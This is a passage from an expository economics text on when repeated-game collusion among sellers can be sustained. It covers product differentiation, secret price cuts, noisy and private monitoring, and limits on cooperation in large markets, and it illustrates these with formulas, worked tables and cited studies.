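Even in this simple example, differentiation has no consistent effect on collusion, because making the products less alike first raises the threshold and then lowers it. In the second row, a seller can still take the whole market with a large enough price cut, and a price war leaves it with more than half its usual profit. When the products differ more, undercutting brings in so little that the sellers again need less patience.

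Product differentiation allows impatient sellers to settle for a lower price. Keppo and colleagues prove that the critical discount factor then rises with the price that two sellers want to hold, because a seller can attract more buyers when its rival charges more. In the first row of the table, the threshold is 0.53 for a price of 60, but only 0.34 for 55 and 0.14 for 50. At 50, each seller earns 39 more than in the one-shot equilibrium and could gain only about 6 by undercutting. Near the one-shot price, each seller already charges almost the most profitable price given its rival's price, so it gains little by changing it.

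### Do more sellers always make collusion harder?

Coleff and Rubbini (2025) argue that the usual focus on the critical discount factor leaves out how much sellers could gain from colluding. Adding a seller reduces each seller's share of the collusive profit, but it may reduce competitive profits more. The table shows this for sellers who choose quantities, using the demand and cost of the running example.

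| Sellers | Profit of each without collusion | Profit of each at a price of 60 | Gain | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 711 | 800 | 89 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 533 | 133 | 33% |
| 4 | 256 | 400 | 144 | 56% |
| 5 | 178 | 320 | 142 | 80% |
| 10 | 53 | 160 | 107 | 203% |

Collusion raises each seller's profit by more when there are four sellers than when there are two, and the percentage gain keeps rising with the number of sellers. The monopoly price is still harder to sustain with four, because four quantity-setters need a δ of 0.61 and two need only 0.53. But sellers who are too impatient to sustain the monopoly price can sustain a lower one. At a δ of 0.4, the best sustainable agreement raises each seller's profit by about 121 with four sellers, compared with 83 with two.

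Coleff and Rubbini find similar results for price competition when the products are different enough. When sellers of identical products compete on price, competitive profits are already zero with two sellers, so adding another can only reduce the gain from collusion. Coleff and Rubbini study the incentive to collude and deliberately leave out the difficulty of coordinating and monitoring a larger group. Their argument may help explain why cartels with many members form, but it doesn't show that they last longer than small ones.

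In some industries, the seller that wins a contract needs its rivals' help to complete it, for instance as subcontractors. *Not from Concentrate*, by Barry, Hatfield and colleagues, examines these markets. When a company sells shares to the public for the first time, the investment bank that wins the business typically brings in other banks to help with the sale. If a bank wins by cutting its fee, the others can refuse to join or demand more money.

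This punishment can reduce the gain from undercutting even before a price war begins. In the plain price game, ten sellers need a δ of at least 0.90 to sustain a price of 60. If a lack of cooperation halved the undercutting seller's profit to 800, its gain would fall from 1,440 to 640, and the threshold would fall to 0.80. A market of many small firms, none able to complete a large order alone, may therefore be less competitive than it looks.

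## What happens when price cuts cannot be seen?

Grim trigger works only if sellers notice a price cut. In the examples so far, they see every price, but a seller could publish a price of 60 and quietly offer a large buyer 55. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that such secret discounts are the main obstacle to collusion. Rivals match a discount once they discover it, so it is profitable only while it stays secret. In his view, sellers who can't detect discounts quickly must keep their agreed price close to the competitive level, where there is less to gain by cheating.

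### How rivals might detect a secret discount

A seller who gives many discounts is likely to be found out. If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount, they have a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one after 100 discounts, and almost a 100 per cent chance after 1,000. Stigler therefore expected sellers to keep to the agreed price with small buyers and to cheat with a few large ones. He expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because everyone then sees every price. He expected it to work worst where the important buyers keep changing, as in construction, because nobody can tell which seller a new buyer would have chosen without a secret discount.

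Sellers who cannot see a rival's price cut can still notice that they are losing customers. But customers also leave for other reasons, so sellers have to judge whether their losses come from cheating or bad luck. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game of dice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 may put up with losing 20, but after losing 400 out of 1,000, the same share, will conclude that the die is unfair.

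Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could win before its rivals became suspicious. In one example, ten sellers share 100 buyers, and each buyer has a 90 per cent chance of returning to its usual seller. A rival becomes suspicious if it loses unusually many customers and unusually many of them go to the same competitor. Stigler set the thresholds so that both would happen by chance about one time in ten. A cheat could then raise its sales by about 5 per cent at the expense of each rival, or about 50 per cent in total. If the nine rivals pooled their information, the cheat could gain only about 29 per cent.

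A seller that secretly cuts its price gains more in total when it has more rivals, because it can take customers from each of them. With more buyers, chance matters less and cheating shows up sooner. Four times as many buyers roughly halves what a cheating seller can take from each rival.

Stigler's data on eight American steel products in 1939 fit his emphasis on information. Average discounts from the list price were larger for products whose prices varied more from one sale to another. The average discount was 8.8 per cent for cold-rolled strip, which had the least concentrated production, and 3.2 per cent for structural shapes, which had the most concentrated. Stigler called his evidence fairly favourable but not strong.

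His calculations show when a seller should suspect a price cut, but not how it should respond, given that the suspicion may be wrong. To work out the response, we need a repeated game in which sellers cannot see each other's prices.

### When a slump looks like a price cut

Ellison works through a simple price-setting model of this kind. Jean Tirole's textbook made a version of it standard. Two sellers with the same cost choose prices in each period. With probability 1 − α, demand is normal and buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices are the same. With probability α there is a slump, and nobody buys anything. Slumps are independent of one another. Each seller sees its own sales but not its rival's price or sales, so a seller who sells nothing can't tell whether there was a slump or its rival undercut it.

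If A kept charging 60 however often it sold nothing, B could undercut it in every period without being punished. A period without sales must therefore lead to some punishment, even though B may not have undercut A.

Suppose the sellers charge the agreed price until one of them sells nothing, then fight a price war by charging a price equal to cost for T periods, and then return to the agreed price. Both know when to start the war, because in a slump neither sells anything, and a seller who undercuts knows that its rival has sold nothing. During the war, a seller who charges a different price makes no profit and can't shorten the war, so neither has a reason to deviate.

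To find out whether they would keep to the agreed price, let V be the value of a seller's profits at the start of a period in which both charge it. If demand is normal, the seller earns π/2 and expects V again in the next period. If there is a slump, it earns nothing and has to wait T + 1 periods to get back to V. Therefore

V = (1 − α)(π/2 + δV) + αδ^(T+1)V,

which gives

V = (1 − α)(π/2) / [1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)].

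A seller who slightly undercuts earns just under π if demand is normal. Its rival sells nothing whether or not there is a slump, so a war is certain. Keeping to the agreed price is at least as good if

V ≥ (1 − α)π + δ^(T+1)V.

Substituting for V and cancelling (1 − α)π leaves

1 − δ^(T+1) ≥ 2[1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)],

or, after rearranging,

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

When α is zero, this is the earlier condition for a price war of T periods between two sellers who see each other's prices.

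Suppose that α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. With T = 1, the left-hand side is 0.972, so a one-period price war is too short. With T = 2, it is 1.037, so two periods are enough. The table gives the values for a price of 60, where π is 1,600.

| Length of price war | Value of keeping to 60 | Value of undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 6,606 | 6,790 |
| 2 periods | 6,149 | 5,922 |
| 3 periods | 5,788 | 5,238 |
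| 10 periods | 4,539 | 2,864 |
| Forever | 3,789 | 1,440 |

A two-period price war gives each seller profits worth about 3.8π, compared with 2.4π under grim trigger. If the sellers could see each other's prices, they would ignore slumps, and each seller's profits would be worth 4.5π.

### Price wars without cheating

In this equilibrium no seller undercuts, but price wars still recur. The agreed price lasts ten periods on average before a slump sets off a two-period price war, so the sellers spend about a sixth of the time at war. Each seller can work out that its rival didn't cheat, because cheating is unprofitable. They still go through with the price war because cheating would become profitable if they didn't.

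The length of a price war matters more when sellers cannot see each other's prices, because they have to fight after every slump. A seller who undercuts gains an extra 800 by taking the whole market, so a war must cost at least 800 in present value to deter undercutting. A two-period war costs 1,051, while the permanent war of grim trigger costs 3,411, more than four times what is needed, and starts at the first slump. If each period has a one-in-ten chance of a slump, grim trigger has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of keeping the price at 60 for 50 periods.

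Grim trigger's one advantage is that, when α is less than one half, it works for less patient sellers than a shorter war does, because longer wars make the condition easier to meet. Sellers still need a δ of at least 1/[2(1 − α)], which is about 0.56 when α is 0.1. More patient sellers can use a shorter war and keep more of their profit.

When slumps are frequent, the sellers must hold price wars more often and for longer. The next table shows results for two sellers with a δ of 0.9. Its last column compares their profits with what they would earn if they could see each other's prices.

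| Chance of a slump | Shortest sufficient war | Share of periods at war | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 periods | 17% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 2 periods | 29% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 4 periods | 55% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 8 periods | 76% | 67% |
| 0.45 | None is long enough | – | – |

If slumps are at least as common as normal periods, the threat of a price war cannot keep the price above cost, no matter how long the war would last or how patient the two sellers are.

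### More than two sellers

With n sellers, each earns π/n instead of π/2 when demand is normal, and the condition becomes

n(1 − α)δ + (nα − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ n − 1.

Under a permanent price war, the sellers need

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − α).

The numerator is the critical discount factor from the game with visible prices. When α is 0.1, two sellers need a δ of at least 0.56, five need 0.89 and nine need 0.99. Ten would need a δ of 1, which is impossible if they discount the future. In general, n has to be smaller than 1/α.

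A different punishment doesn't remove this limit, as long as the sellers divide the market equally and treat each other alike. Undercutting gives a seller an extra (1 − 1/n)π if demand is normal. It also makes a war certain in a period when there would otherwise have been none. A war must therefore cost each seller at least (1 − 1/n)π. Since slumps set off wars by accident with probability α, these accidents cost each seller at least α(1 − 1/n)π per period on average. Subtracting this from its expected profit in a normal period leaves at most

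(1 − α)π/n − α(1 − 1/n)π = (1/n − α)π.

For two sellers and an α of 0.1, this profit is 640 per period, compared with 720 if prices were visible. Greater patience doesn't help them recover the other 80. For ten sellers and the same α, the profit is zero.

Even rare slumps greatly reduce the number of sellers who can collude. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the limit for sellers who change prices weekly falls from about a thousand to 91 if there is a slump in one week in a hundred and they see only their own sales.

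### A low market price as the trigger

In this model, a seller's sales either continue as normal or disappear. More often, the evidence varies by degree. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models sellers of an identical product who choose quantities. The market price depends on their total output and on a random change in demand. Each seller sees the price but not the others' output or the change in demand. The market is otherwise stable, and the sellers know each other's costs.

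The sellers choose a trigger price. They restrict output until the market price falls below it, then produce the one-shot equilibrium quantities for a fixed time, and then restrict output again. A seller who produces slightly more than its share earns more today but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. In equilibrium these two effects balance, so no seller gains by producing more or less.

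The table compares three arrangements that two sellers could sustain in the quantity-setting version of the running example, with a δ of 0.9. In this example, random changes in demand move the price up or down, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 per cent.

| | 20 units each, ten-period war | 20 units each, permanent war | 22 units each, permanent war |
|---|---|---|---|
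| Expected price | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Trigger price | 56.70 | 55.50 | 50.90 |
| Chance of a war starting each period | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| Value of each seller's profits | 7,600 | 7,670 | 7,720 |

Whether permanent punishment is wasteful depends on the kind of noise. In this model, a permanent war is better for the sellers than a temporary one, because a harsher punishment lets them set a lower trigger price and start wars less often. A temporary war is better in the price-setting model with vanishing demand. There, a seller with no sales has the same evidence however long the war will be, so a harsher punishment doesn't make wars less frequent.

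The last column illustrates another result, which Green and Porter credit to a separate paper by Porter. Sellers who can't see each other's output do best by producing more than the monopoly output. They earn a little less in normal periods, but they are less tempted to cheat and so need fewer price wars.

Green and Porter contrast their theory with Friedman's, in which the threat of punishment deters all cheating and so is never carried out. An economist looking at a steady price might be unable to tell whether the sellers were colluding. In Green and Porter's model, prices fall sharply from time to time, stay low for a while and recover without any obvious change in costs or demand. If they are right, this pattern can be a sign of a cartel that is working. Economists had usually taken it as a sign that a cartel was breaking down, and some had concluded that governments needn't intervene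 in such markets.

In an example with weekly prices, a price war has a 2.5 per cent chance of starting each week and lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. They chose these figures to resemble Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s. They thought it most natural to assume an explicit agreement, because the sellers have to agree on the trigger price, how long a war lasts and when each one begins.

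### The best use of a noisy price

Sellers don't have to punish for a fixed time or return to the one-shot equilibrium. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) looked for the most profitable equilibrium in Green and Porter's model when all sellers behave alike. They found that one of the best equilibria needs only two levels of output and two ranges of prices.

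The sellers begin with the low output. If the price falls into a range that suggests cheating, they switch to the high output, which starts a price war more severe than the one-shot equilibrium. They return to the low output when the price falls into the other range. A low price during the war makes this return more likely, because it suggests that everyone is taking part in the punishment. The length of a war therefore depends on prices rather than on a set number of periods.

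Sellers do best by switching between two extremes because some prices are stronger evidence of cheating than others. To deter a seller from overproducing, overproduction must raise its expected punishment by enough. The sellers could achieve this with a mild punishment after many prices, or with the most severe one after only the most suspicious prices. According to a passage by Pearce quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), a wider range of prices has a "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior". Sellers who used it would punish each other by mistake more often.

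Abreu and colleagues prove the result by reducing the repeated game to a set of single-period games. In each of these, a seller's payoff is today's profit plus a promised future value that depends on today's price. The promised values must come from equilibria, so they lie between the worst equilibrium value and the best.

### Punishing only the suspect

A price war hurts every seller. If the evidence suggests that one seller cheated, the others can punish it by taking some of its market share instead. Ellison notes that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin showed in 1994 that this avoids most of the waste in many models, because the other sellers gain what the suspect loses. It can't work in Green and Porter's model, where the price falls by the same amount whoever overproduces, so sellers can't tell from the price who did it.

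Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study a market closer to Stigler's, in which prices are secret but everyone can see how much each seller sold. A seller with unusually high sales may have cut its price, or may just have been lucky. In their model, sellers can't raise profits above the competitive level by threatening a general price war after lopsided sales, but they can with an arrangement that treats the seller with high sales differently from the others.

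### When each seller sees something different

When all the sellers see the same market price, they can use it to decide together when to start a price war. But often each seller sees only its own sales and doesn't know what its rivals have seen. Game theorists call this private monitoring.

Suppose each seller's buyers stay away in one period out of ten, independently of what happens to the other seller. Both sellers are supposed to charge 60 and to start a price war if they sell nothing. In one period, A sells nothing. If B is following the plan, it hasn't cut its price, so A concludes that its own buyers stayed away. B has probably sold its usual 20 units and will charge 60 again. Starting a war would cost A its share of the profit, so A would rather overlook the lost sales. But if A always overlooks them, B can undercut it without being punished.

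Kosenok (2005), in *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring*, explains that the sellers have no shared evidence on which to coordinate. He reports that Matsushima and Compte found broad classes of games in which this prevents any cooperation. Those results assume that players can use only certain strategies, and game theorists have found more elaborate strategies that sustain cooperation in some games. Players can also get close to the full value of cooperation if they nearly always see the same thing.

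In Kosenok's own model, noise does much less harm if it has known limits. Two sellers choose quantities, and the price can differ from its expected value by only a limited amount. If both see the same price, a price below the normal range proves that a seller has overproduced. They can therefore threaten permanent punishment without losing profit, because sellers who keep to the agreed output never trigger it. In the units of the running example, two sellers with a δ of 0.53, the threshold for visible outputs, can keep the expected price at 60 if the actual price never differs from it by more than 2.50.

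If each seller sees a different price, a seller who detects cheating can't be sure that the other knows it has been detected. In Kosenok's modified grim trigger, the seller who detects cheating produces a large quantity in the next period, and the other learns from the resulting low price that the punishment has begun. As long as the noise is small enough, the sellers again need no more patience than they would if they could see everything.

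Sellers could also tell each other what they have seen. Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima published models in 1998 in which players announce their private observations from time to time. Everyone hears the announcements and can base the same punishment on them. The players must have no reason to lie, which is possible if each player's report affects only how the others are treated.

Exchanging sales figures can support collusion even if the figures are unverified and contain no promises about future prices. Many cartels have exchanged figures that nobody could check until much later. Awaya and Krishna explain why a cheat who reports normal sales may still be caught. Sellers who charge the same price tend to have good and bad periods together, so a seller can use its own sales to predict its rival's. If seller B secretly cuts its price, it can no longer predict seller A's sales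 well. B doesn't know what A will report, so it can't invent a figure that is sure to match, and repeated mismatches would reveal the cheating.

*Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes how a cartel can enforce an agreement without observing any of its members' prices, sales or costs.

When one of Keppo and colleagues' pricing agents had less access to its competitor's past prices, the price was 7 per cent above the one-shot equilibrium, instead of 22 per cent. In their theoretical model, a seller who can't reliably detect price cuts can't credibly threaten to punish them, so the sellers need more patience to sustain collusion.

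Ellison also cites work by Sugaya and Wolitzky in which secrecy helps a cartel because sellers find it harder to tell when cheating would be profitable. Hiding booms helped in much the same way.

### When a quick response makes matters worse

Responding quickly helps sellers who see every price, but it can make collusion impossible when prices are noisy. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove this in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (2007) for two sellers of an identical product who choose quantities. They assume that information arrives continuously without sudden events, that sellers can respond to it quickly, and that the price depends only on total output. As the time between decisions shrinks to zero, the most the sellers can earn falls to the one-shot equilibrium profit.

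Prices over a short period give sellers little information about whether a rival has cheated. Suppose each seller in the running example makes 20 units a month and has a monthly δ of 0.9, so its future profits are worth 8,000. A cheat who makes 30 units gains 100 a month and lowers the expected price from 60 to 50. Random changes in demand give the monthly average price a standard deviation of 10. The daily average has a standard deviation of about 55, so a fall of 10 is very hard to detect from a single day's prices.

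Suppose also that a price war would destroy all future profits, the harshest punishment possible. Cheating is then deterred only if a month of it raises the chance of a war by at least 100/8,000, or one in 80. The most efficient rule is to start a war whenever the average price falls below a cutoff. The table gives a rough estimate of how often this rule would start a war when every seller was honest.

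| Sellers review the price | Time between false alarms | Cost of false alarms per month |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 1,570 months | 5 |
| Once a day | 71 months | 112 |
| Once an hour | 13 months | 635 |

Collusion raises each seller's profit by only 89 a month, so with daily reviews the false alarms already cost more than it brings in.

Sellers who can act every day would have trouble keeping an agreement to review the price only once a month, because they would still see the daily prices. After a run of high prices, a seller could safely overproduce for the rest of the month, and after a run of low ones it would want to cut output to avoid a price war. Each seller would also expect the other to cut output to help prevent the war, which makes overproducing early in the month more attractive.

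Taking turns doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one seller produces the monopoly output while the other waits. To stop the waiting seller from producing secretly, they could make it wait longer whenever the price is low. But the active seller would then overproduce to lower the price and extend its turn. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that even payments between the sellers fail for a similar reason. The sellers can't tell from a low price which of them caused it.

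The result depends on how information arrives. If cheating makes some sudden, noticeable event more likely, sellers can wait for that event before starting a price war, and some collusion survives however quickly they can act. When information arrives continuously, an intermediate interval between decisions is best for collusion, partly because a long one gives a cheat more time to profit. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested this in the laboratory in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* and found that responding quickly no longer helped collusion when prices were noisy.

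A high discount factor alone is therefore not enough. Shorter periods bring δ closer to 1 but also leave less evidence in each period. In *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) derive a general limit on how strongly players can motivate each other, based on how patient they are, how precisely they can observe one another, and how much their payoffs vary.

A cartel of companies that made lysine, an amino acid, had this problem. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount, the cartel first set a target price and watched whether the market kept to it. When the price fell, European executives blamed the American company ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but they couldn't prove it from the price alone. The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's sales figures every month. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those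 that had sold less than theirs.

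## Can a very large population of sellers sustain high prices?

Grim trigger can sustain high prices with any number of sellers if they are patient enough. With n sellers, the discount factor δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which rises as each seller's share shrinks. Even a thousand sellers who change prices weekly could meet this condition. But large numbers cause two problems that the condition leaves out. Rivals may not notice one seller's price cut, and if every price cut starts a general price war, a mistake by any one seller is enough to end the high price.

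### One mistake among many

Suppose fifty sellers follow grim trigger at a price of 60 and see every price, but each has a 1 per cent chance per period of undercutting by mistake. The chance that nobody errs in a given period is 0.99^50, or about 0.605, so the high price has a 39.5 per cent chance of ending in any period. On average it lasts 1/0.395, or about 2.5 periods.

| Sellers | Chance that somebody errs in a period | Average life of the high price |
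|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 50 periods |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10.5 periods |
| 50 | 39.5% | 2.5 periods |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.6 periods |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 1 period |

With so little future to lose, the sellers wouldn't keep to the high price even for 2.5 periods. Each of the fifty earns 32 per period, so it can expect at most about 81 before the price war begins, compared with 1,600 from undercutting immediately. If z is the chance that a seller errs in a given period, grim trigger is an equilibrium only if

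δ(1 − z)^n ≥ 1 − 1/n.

This is the condition for hidden price cuts, with the chance of a slump, α, replaced by the chance that at least one seller errs. That condition required n to be smaller than 1/α. The limit is tighter here because the chance of an error grows with the number of sellers. For small z, this chance is roughly nz, so n has to be smaller than about 1/√z. If each seller errs once in a hundred periods, at most ten can keep the price high. If each errs once in ten thousand, the limit is about a hundred.

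### When one seller disappears in the total

In many markets, sellers see only a total or an average, such as the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand. In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, first published in 1980, Green (1982) asks whether Stigler's kind of collusion can survive as such a market grows. One way he enlarges the market is by adding copies of it, which keeps the number of firms per customer and the competitive price the same but makes each firm a smaller part of the whole. Green shows that this collusion fails unless firms have extraordinarily precise information, because no single firm is visible enough for the others to respond to it.

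This result depends on the noise. Without it, even a tiny firm would change the total by a definite amount, and its rivals could punish it. In Brock and Scheinkman's model, sellers could still collude in a copied market because they saw every price.

Green considered only trigger strategies. Sabourian, in *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes* (1990), showed under further assumptions that any subgame-perfect equilibrium of such a game comes close to one-shot behaviour. His players see only a random signal that depends on how many of them chose each action, not on who chose it.

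Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, calculate how close it must come. Suppose one player's choice can change the probability of any publicly visible event by at most γ. A player who departs from the plan can lose at most its whole future, which is worth no more than δ/(1 − δ) times the largest possible payoff in a period. Departing raises the chance of that loss by at most γ. In equilibrium, no player can therefore be giving up a gain today of more than

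γδ / (1 − δ)

times the largest payoff.

For example, suppose an inspector picks 10 of 10,000 players at random each period and announces what they did, so γ is 0.001. If δ is 0.9, no player can give up more than 0.9 per cent of the largest payoff, so everyone behaves almost as if they were playing only once. If δ is 0.999, the limit rises to 99.9 per cent, which rules out almost nothing.

Pai and colleagues measure a player's influence using differential privacy, a standard computer scientists developed to ensure that published statistics reveal little about any one person. This standard allows probabilities to change by a small proportion, ε, as well as by the absolute amount γ, so the bound contains ε + γ instead of γ.

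They apply the bound to a version of Green and Porter's market in which each of n firms chooses an output between 0 and 1 and the noisy price depends on the average. One firm can move the average by at most 1/n. For a fixed amount of noise, the most that any firm can be giving up is then proportional to

[δ / (1 − δ)] × √(log n) / n.

Going from 100 firms to 10,000 reduces this limit about 70-fold. (Pai and colleagues print the weaker √(log n / n) for this example, which would fall only about 7-fold, but their general result gives the formula above.) Firms could offset this by being more patient, but 1/(1 − δ) would have to rise almost in proportion to n.

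Even without noise, firms that set quantities can have trouble sustaining high prices if the market doesn't grow with their number. According to *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984), the folk theorem continues to hold as the number of firms grows only if demand grows at the same rate. Marginal cost must also be able to rise above the one-shot price, so that no single firm wants to supply an entire growing market.

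When sellers of identical products set prices, behaviour close to the one-shot equilibrium means a price close to cost. In the running example, if no seller can gain more than 16 (1 per cent of the monopoly profit) by undercutting, a large group of sellers can charge at most about 20.20. Dixon (1987), in *Approximate Bertrand Equilibria in a Replicated Industry*, finds that approximate equilibria are also nearly competitive when cost may rise with output, provided the industry is large and the approximation is close. His results depend on which buyers are left for a seller that charges more than its rivals.

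### How much information does a large group need?

If sellers never make mistakes, a group of five or five thousand can use grim trigger knowing only whether anybody undercut in the last period. But if each of 1,000 sellers undercuts by mistake one time in a hundred, somebody undercuts in almost every period. One seller's choice then changes what the group learns only when the other 999 all avoid mistakes, which happens about once in 23,000 periods.

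Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, turn this observation into a general limit. In their model, each player's action leads to an individual outcome, with chance affecting each player's outcome independently. The public signal depends only on these outcomes. The signal's channel capacity, C, is the most it could reduce uncertainty, on average, about all the players' outcomes in a period. Dividing by the number of players gives the per-capita channel capacity, C/n, which is roughly the information available about each player. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, so with 1,000 players it carries at most a thousandth of a bit per player.

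Whether the group can cooperate depends on how C/n compares with the discount rate, 1 − δ. If C/n is much smaller than 1 − δ, the players behave almost as they would in a single round. Because chance affects each player separately, the signal's information about individual players adds up to at most C, which is an average of at most C/n per player. A signal that contains little information about a player changes little with that player's actions, so rewards and punishments based on it can only be weak, unless the player cares a great deal about the future.

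More precisely, the average gain that players give up is at most

√[δC / ((1 − δ)n)] × κ

times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, where κ is larger when there is less noise. The limit applies to the average, so a few closely watched players could still be giving up large gains. It also applies if the players see different signals, or if only a mediator sees the signal and privately tells each player what to do.

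The formula is more useful for showing how the need for information grows than for judging a particular market. With a 1 per cent chance of error, κ is about 139. With a yes-or-no signal and a δ of 0.9, the formula guarantees an average gain below a tenth of the range of payoffs only with at least 12 million players. The calculation for fifty sellers gives a much stronger result because it uses the details of the price game and of grim trigger.

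If players see only one noisy market price, C stays bounded as the number of players n grows, so 1/(1 − δ) must increase at least in proportion to n. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that their limit is close to the best possible. If the group audits each player with some probability every period and publishes the outcome, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative payoffs in games where players' gains from deviating stay bounded. The required patience exceeds the general limit only by a factor of about log n, which is about 7 for a group of 1,000.

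### Punishing everyone or only the culprit

The philosopher David Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people could not. With only two, he argued, each would know that his failure meant "the abandoning of the whole project". Sugaya and Wolitzky quote this passage and prove a version of it. They consider equilibria in which the players' future payoffs always move together along a line, as they do when a price war hurts every seller equally. Such equilibria can sustain cooperation only if 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large in the number of players.

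For example, the fifty sellers could avoid starting a war over every mistake by fighting only if at least k of them undercut in the same period. A seller who undercuts on purpose then causes a war only if exactly k − 1 others undercut by mistake. The rarer this is, the more the war must cost to deter undercutting that gains the seller at least 1,568. In the table, the war is assumed to be just costly enough.

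| Price cuts needed to start a war | Chance of an accidental war in a period | Chance that one more cut tips the balance | Average cost of accidental wars, per seller and period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 61% | 1,013 |
| 2 | 8.9% | 30% | 464 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 7.3% | 295 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 216 |

Each seller earns only 32 per period, so all of these rules cost far more than the high price brings in. The cost falls below 32 only if the sellers wait until 25 of them undercut at once before starting a price war. One seller's price cut would then decide whether the war starts in only about five of every 10^35 periods. To deter that cut, the war would have to destroy profits worth about 10^37, which requires 1/(1 − δ) to be about 10^36, more patience than any real seller has.

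The group avoids this problem if it can punish players one at a time, because each player's treatment then depends only on the evidence about that player. Individual sanctions are a better use of information even when it is scarce. Random audits of a few players at a time can support cooperation at levels of patience where collective punishment fails completely.

Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel with more than 7,000 producers and over 90 per cent of Canadian production. It monitors its members' sales. The federation can have a rule-breaker's premises searched and syrup impounded, and the producer may face fines and eventually lose the farm. Fear of a general price war doesn't seem to be what keeps individual producers in line.

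### Prices that everyone can read

The limits on information matter little when every seller posts its price publicly. Any price change then is certain to alter the public record, so γ in Pai and colleagues' bound is 1 regardless of the number of sellers. The bound becomes δ/(1 − δ) times the largest payoff, which rules nothing out once δ is at least 0.5. Sugaya and Wolitzky's channel capacity grows in proportion to the number of players when the public record covers each one separately, as customer ratings do on eBay and Airbnb, so the information available about each seller doesn't shrink as the market grows.

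In the plain price game, undercutting has a large effect even if prices are secret, because every rival loses all its sales. The results for large games mostly concern markets in which one firm barely affects the others, such as those with many firms choosing quantities.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's positive result doesn't cover the price game either. With clear information about each player, the result would let the group grow much faster than 1/(1 − δ), since it depends on n only through log n. But sellers who can each take the whole market can sustain high prices only if 1 − δ is at most 1/n. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that their theorem fails for price competition if the market grows with the number of sellers, because the gain from undercutting then grows too. If the market's size is fixed, the theorem gives no result for large groups, because each seller's share of the profit becomes too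 small.

Posted prices show who made a mistake, so patient sellers can avoid a general price war. Suppose the fifty sellers have a δ of 0.999, which makes each one's future profits worth about 32,000. A seller who undercuts could make amends by charging more than 60, and so selling nothing, for the next 51 periods, which would cost it slightly more than the 1,568 it gained. The other 49 would serve its customers, so the market's total profit wouldn't fall. If the seller undercut again during those periods, it would have to go without sales for longer. The group would need a general price war only against a seller who had undercut about twenty times without making amends, and so had little future profit left to lose.

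If each seller makes a mistake once in a hundred periods, roughly a third of them would be standing aside at any time. The sellers would also have to agree on a fairly complicated rule, which may be difficult without an explicit arrangement. But the example shows that a large group may still be able to sustain a high price when mistakes are too frequent for grim trigger to work.

Having many sellers also does not guarantee competition when products differ. *Dynamic Behaviour in Large Markets for Differentiated Products* (1987) finds that in a class of such markets, equilibria of the one-shot game always approach the competitive outcome as the number of firms grows, but equilibria of the repeated game need not do so.

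### Sellers who meet at random

Some sellers compete with only part of the market at a time. For example, 1,000 traders might meet in random pairs each period, compete for a customer and not learn each other's names. A trader who loses a customer to a price cut can't later single out the rival who made it.

Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that patient players can still cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. Anyone who meets a defector defects against every partner from then on, which spreads the punishment. The number of defectors nearly doubles each period at first, and defection would reach almost all 1,000 traders in about 13 periods, so the first defector soon meets other defectors.

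If the traders could recognise each other, each could instead use a separate grim trigger with every rival. A defection would then spoil only one relationship, but the same two traders would meet only about once in 1,000 periods. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) explain in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that separate punishments work only if 1 − δ is small compared with 1/n, while contagion requires only that it be small compared with 1/log n. For 1,000 traders, 1/n is 0.001 and 1/log n is about 0.14.

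Contagion is as vulnerable to mistakes as grim trigger. If each of the 1,000 traders errs once in 10,000 periods, a mistake will set off the spread of defection after about ten periods on average. Ellison warned that contagion would fail if even one player were "crazy" and always defected. He thought it fairly implausible to assume that everyone in a large population is rational and knows the others' strategies.

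### Sellers who never cooperate

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a few such players can prevent cooperation even if everybody sees every action. They consider games in which payoffs depend on how many players choose each action, not on who they are. Each player may be a "bad apple" who always takes the same uncooperative action. A rational player could imitate a bad apple, and the others would then see one more bad apple than there really is. One extra is hard to notice in a large group. If there are 100 bad apples on average, one more changes the probability of any range of totals by at most about 4 percentage points. The others can't punish the imitator severely without also punishing everyone in the many cases where the extra bad apple is genuine.

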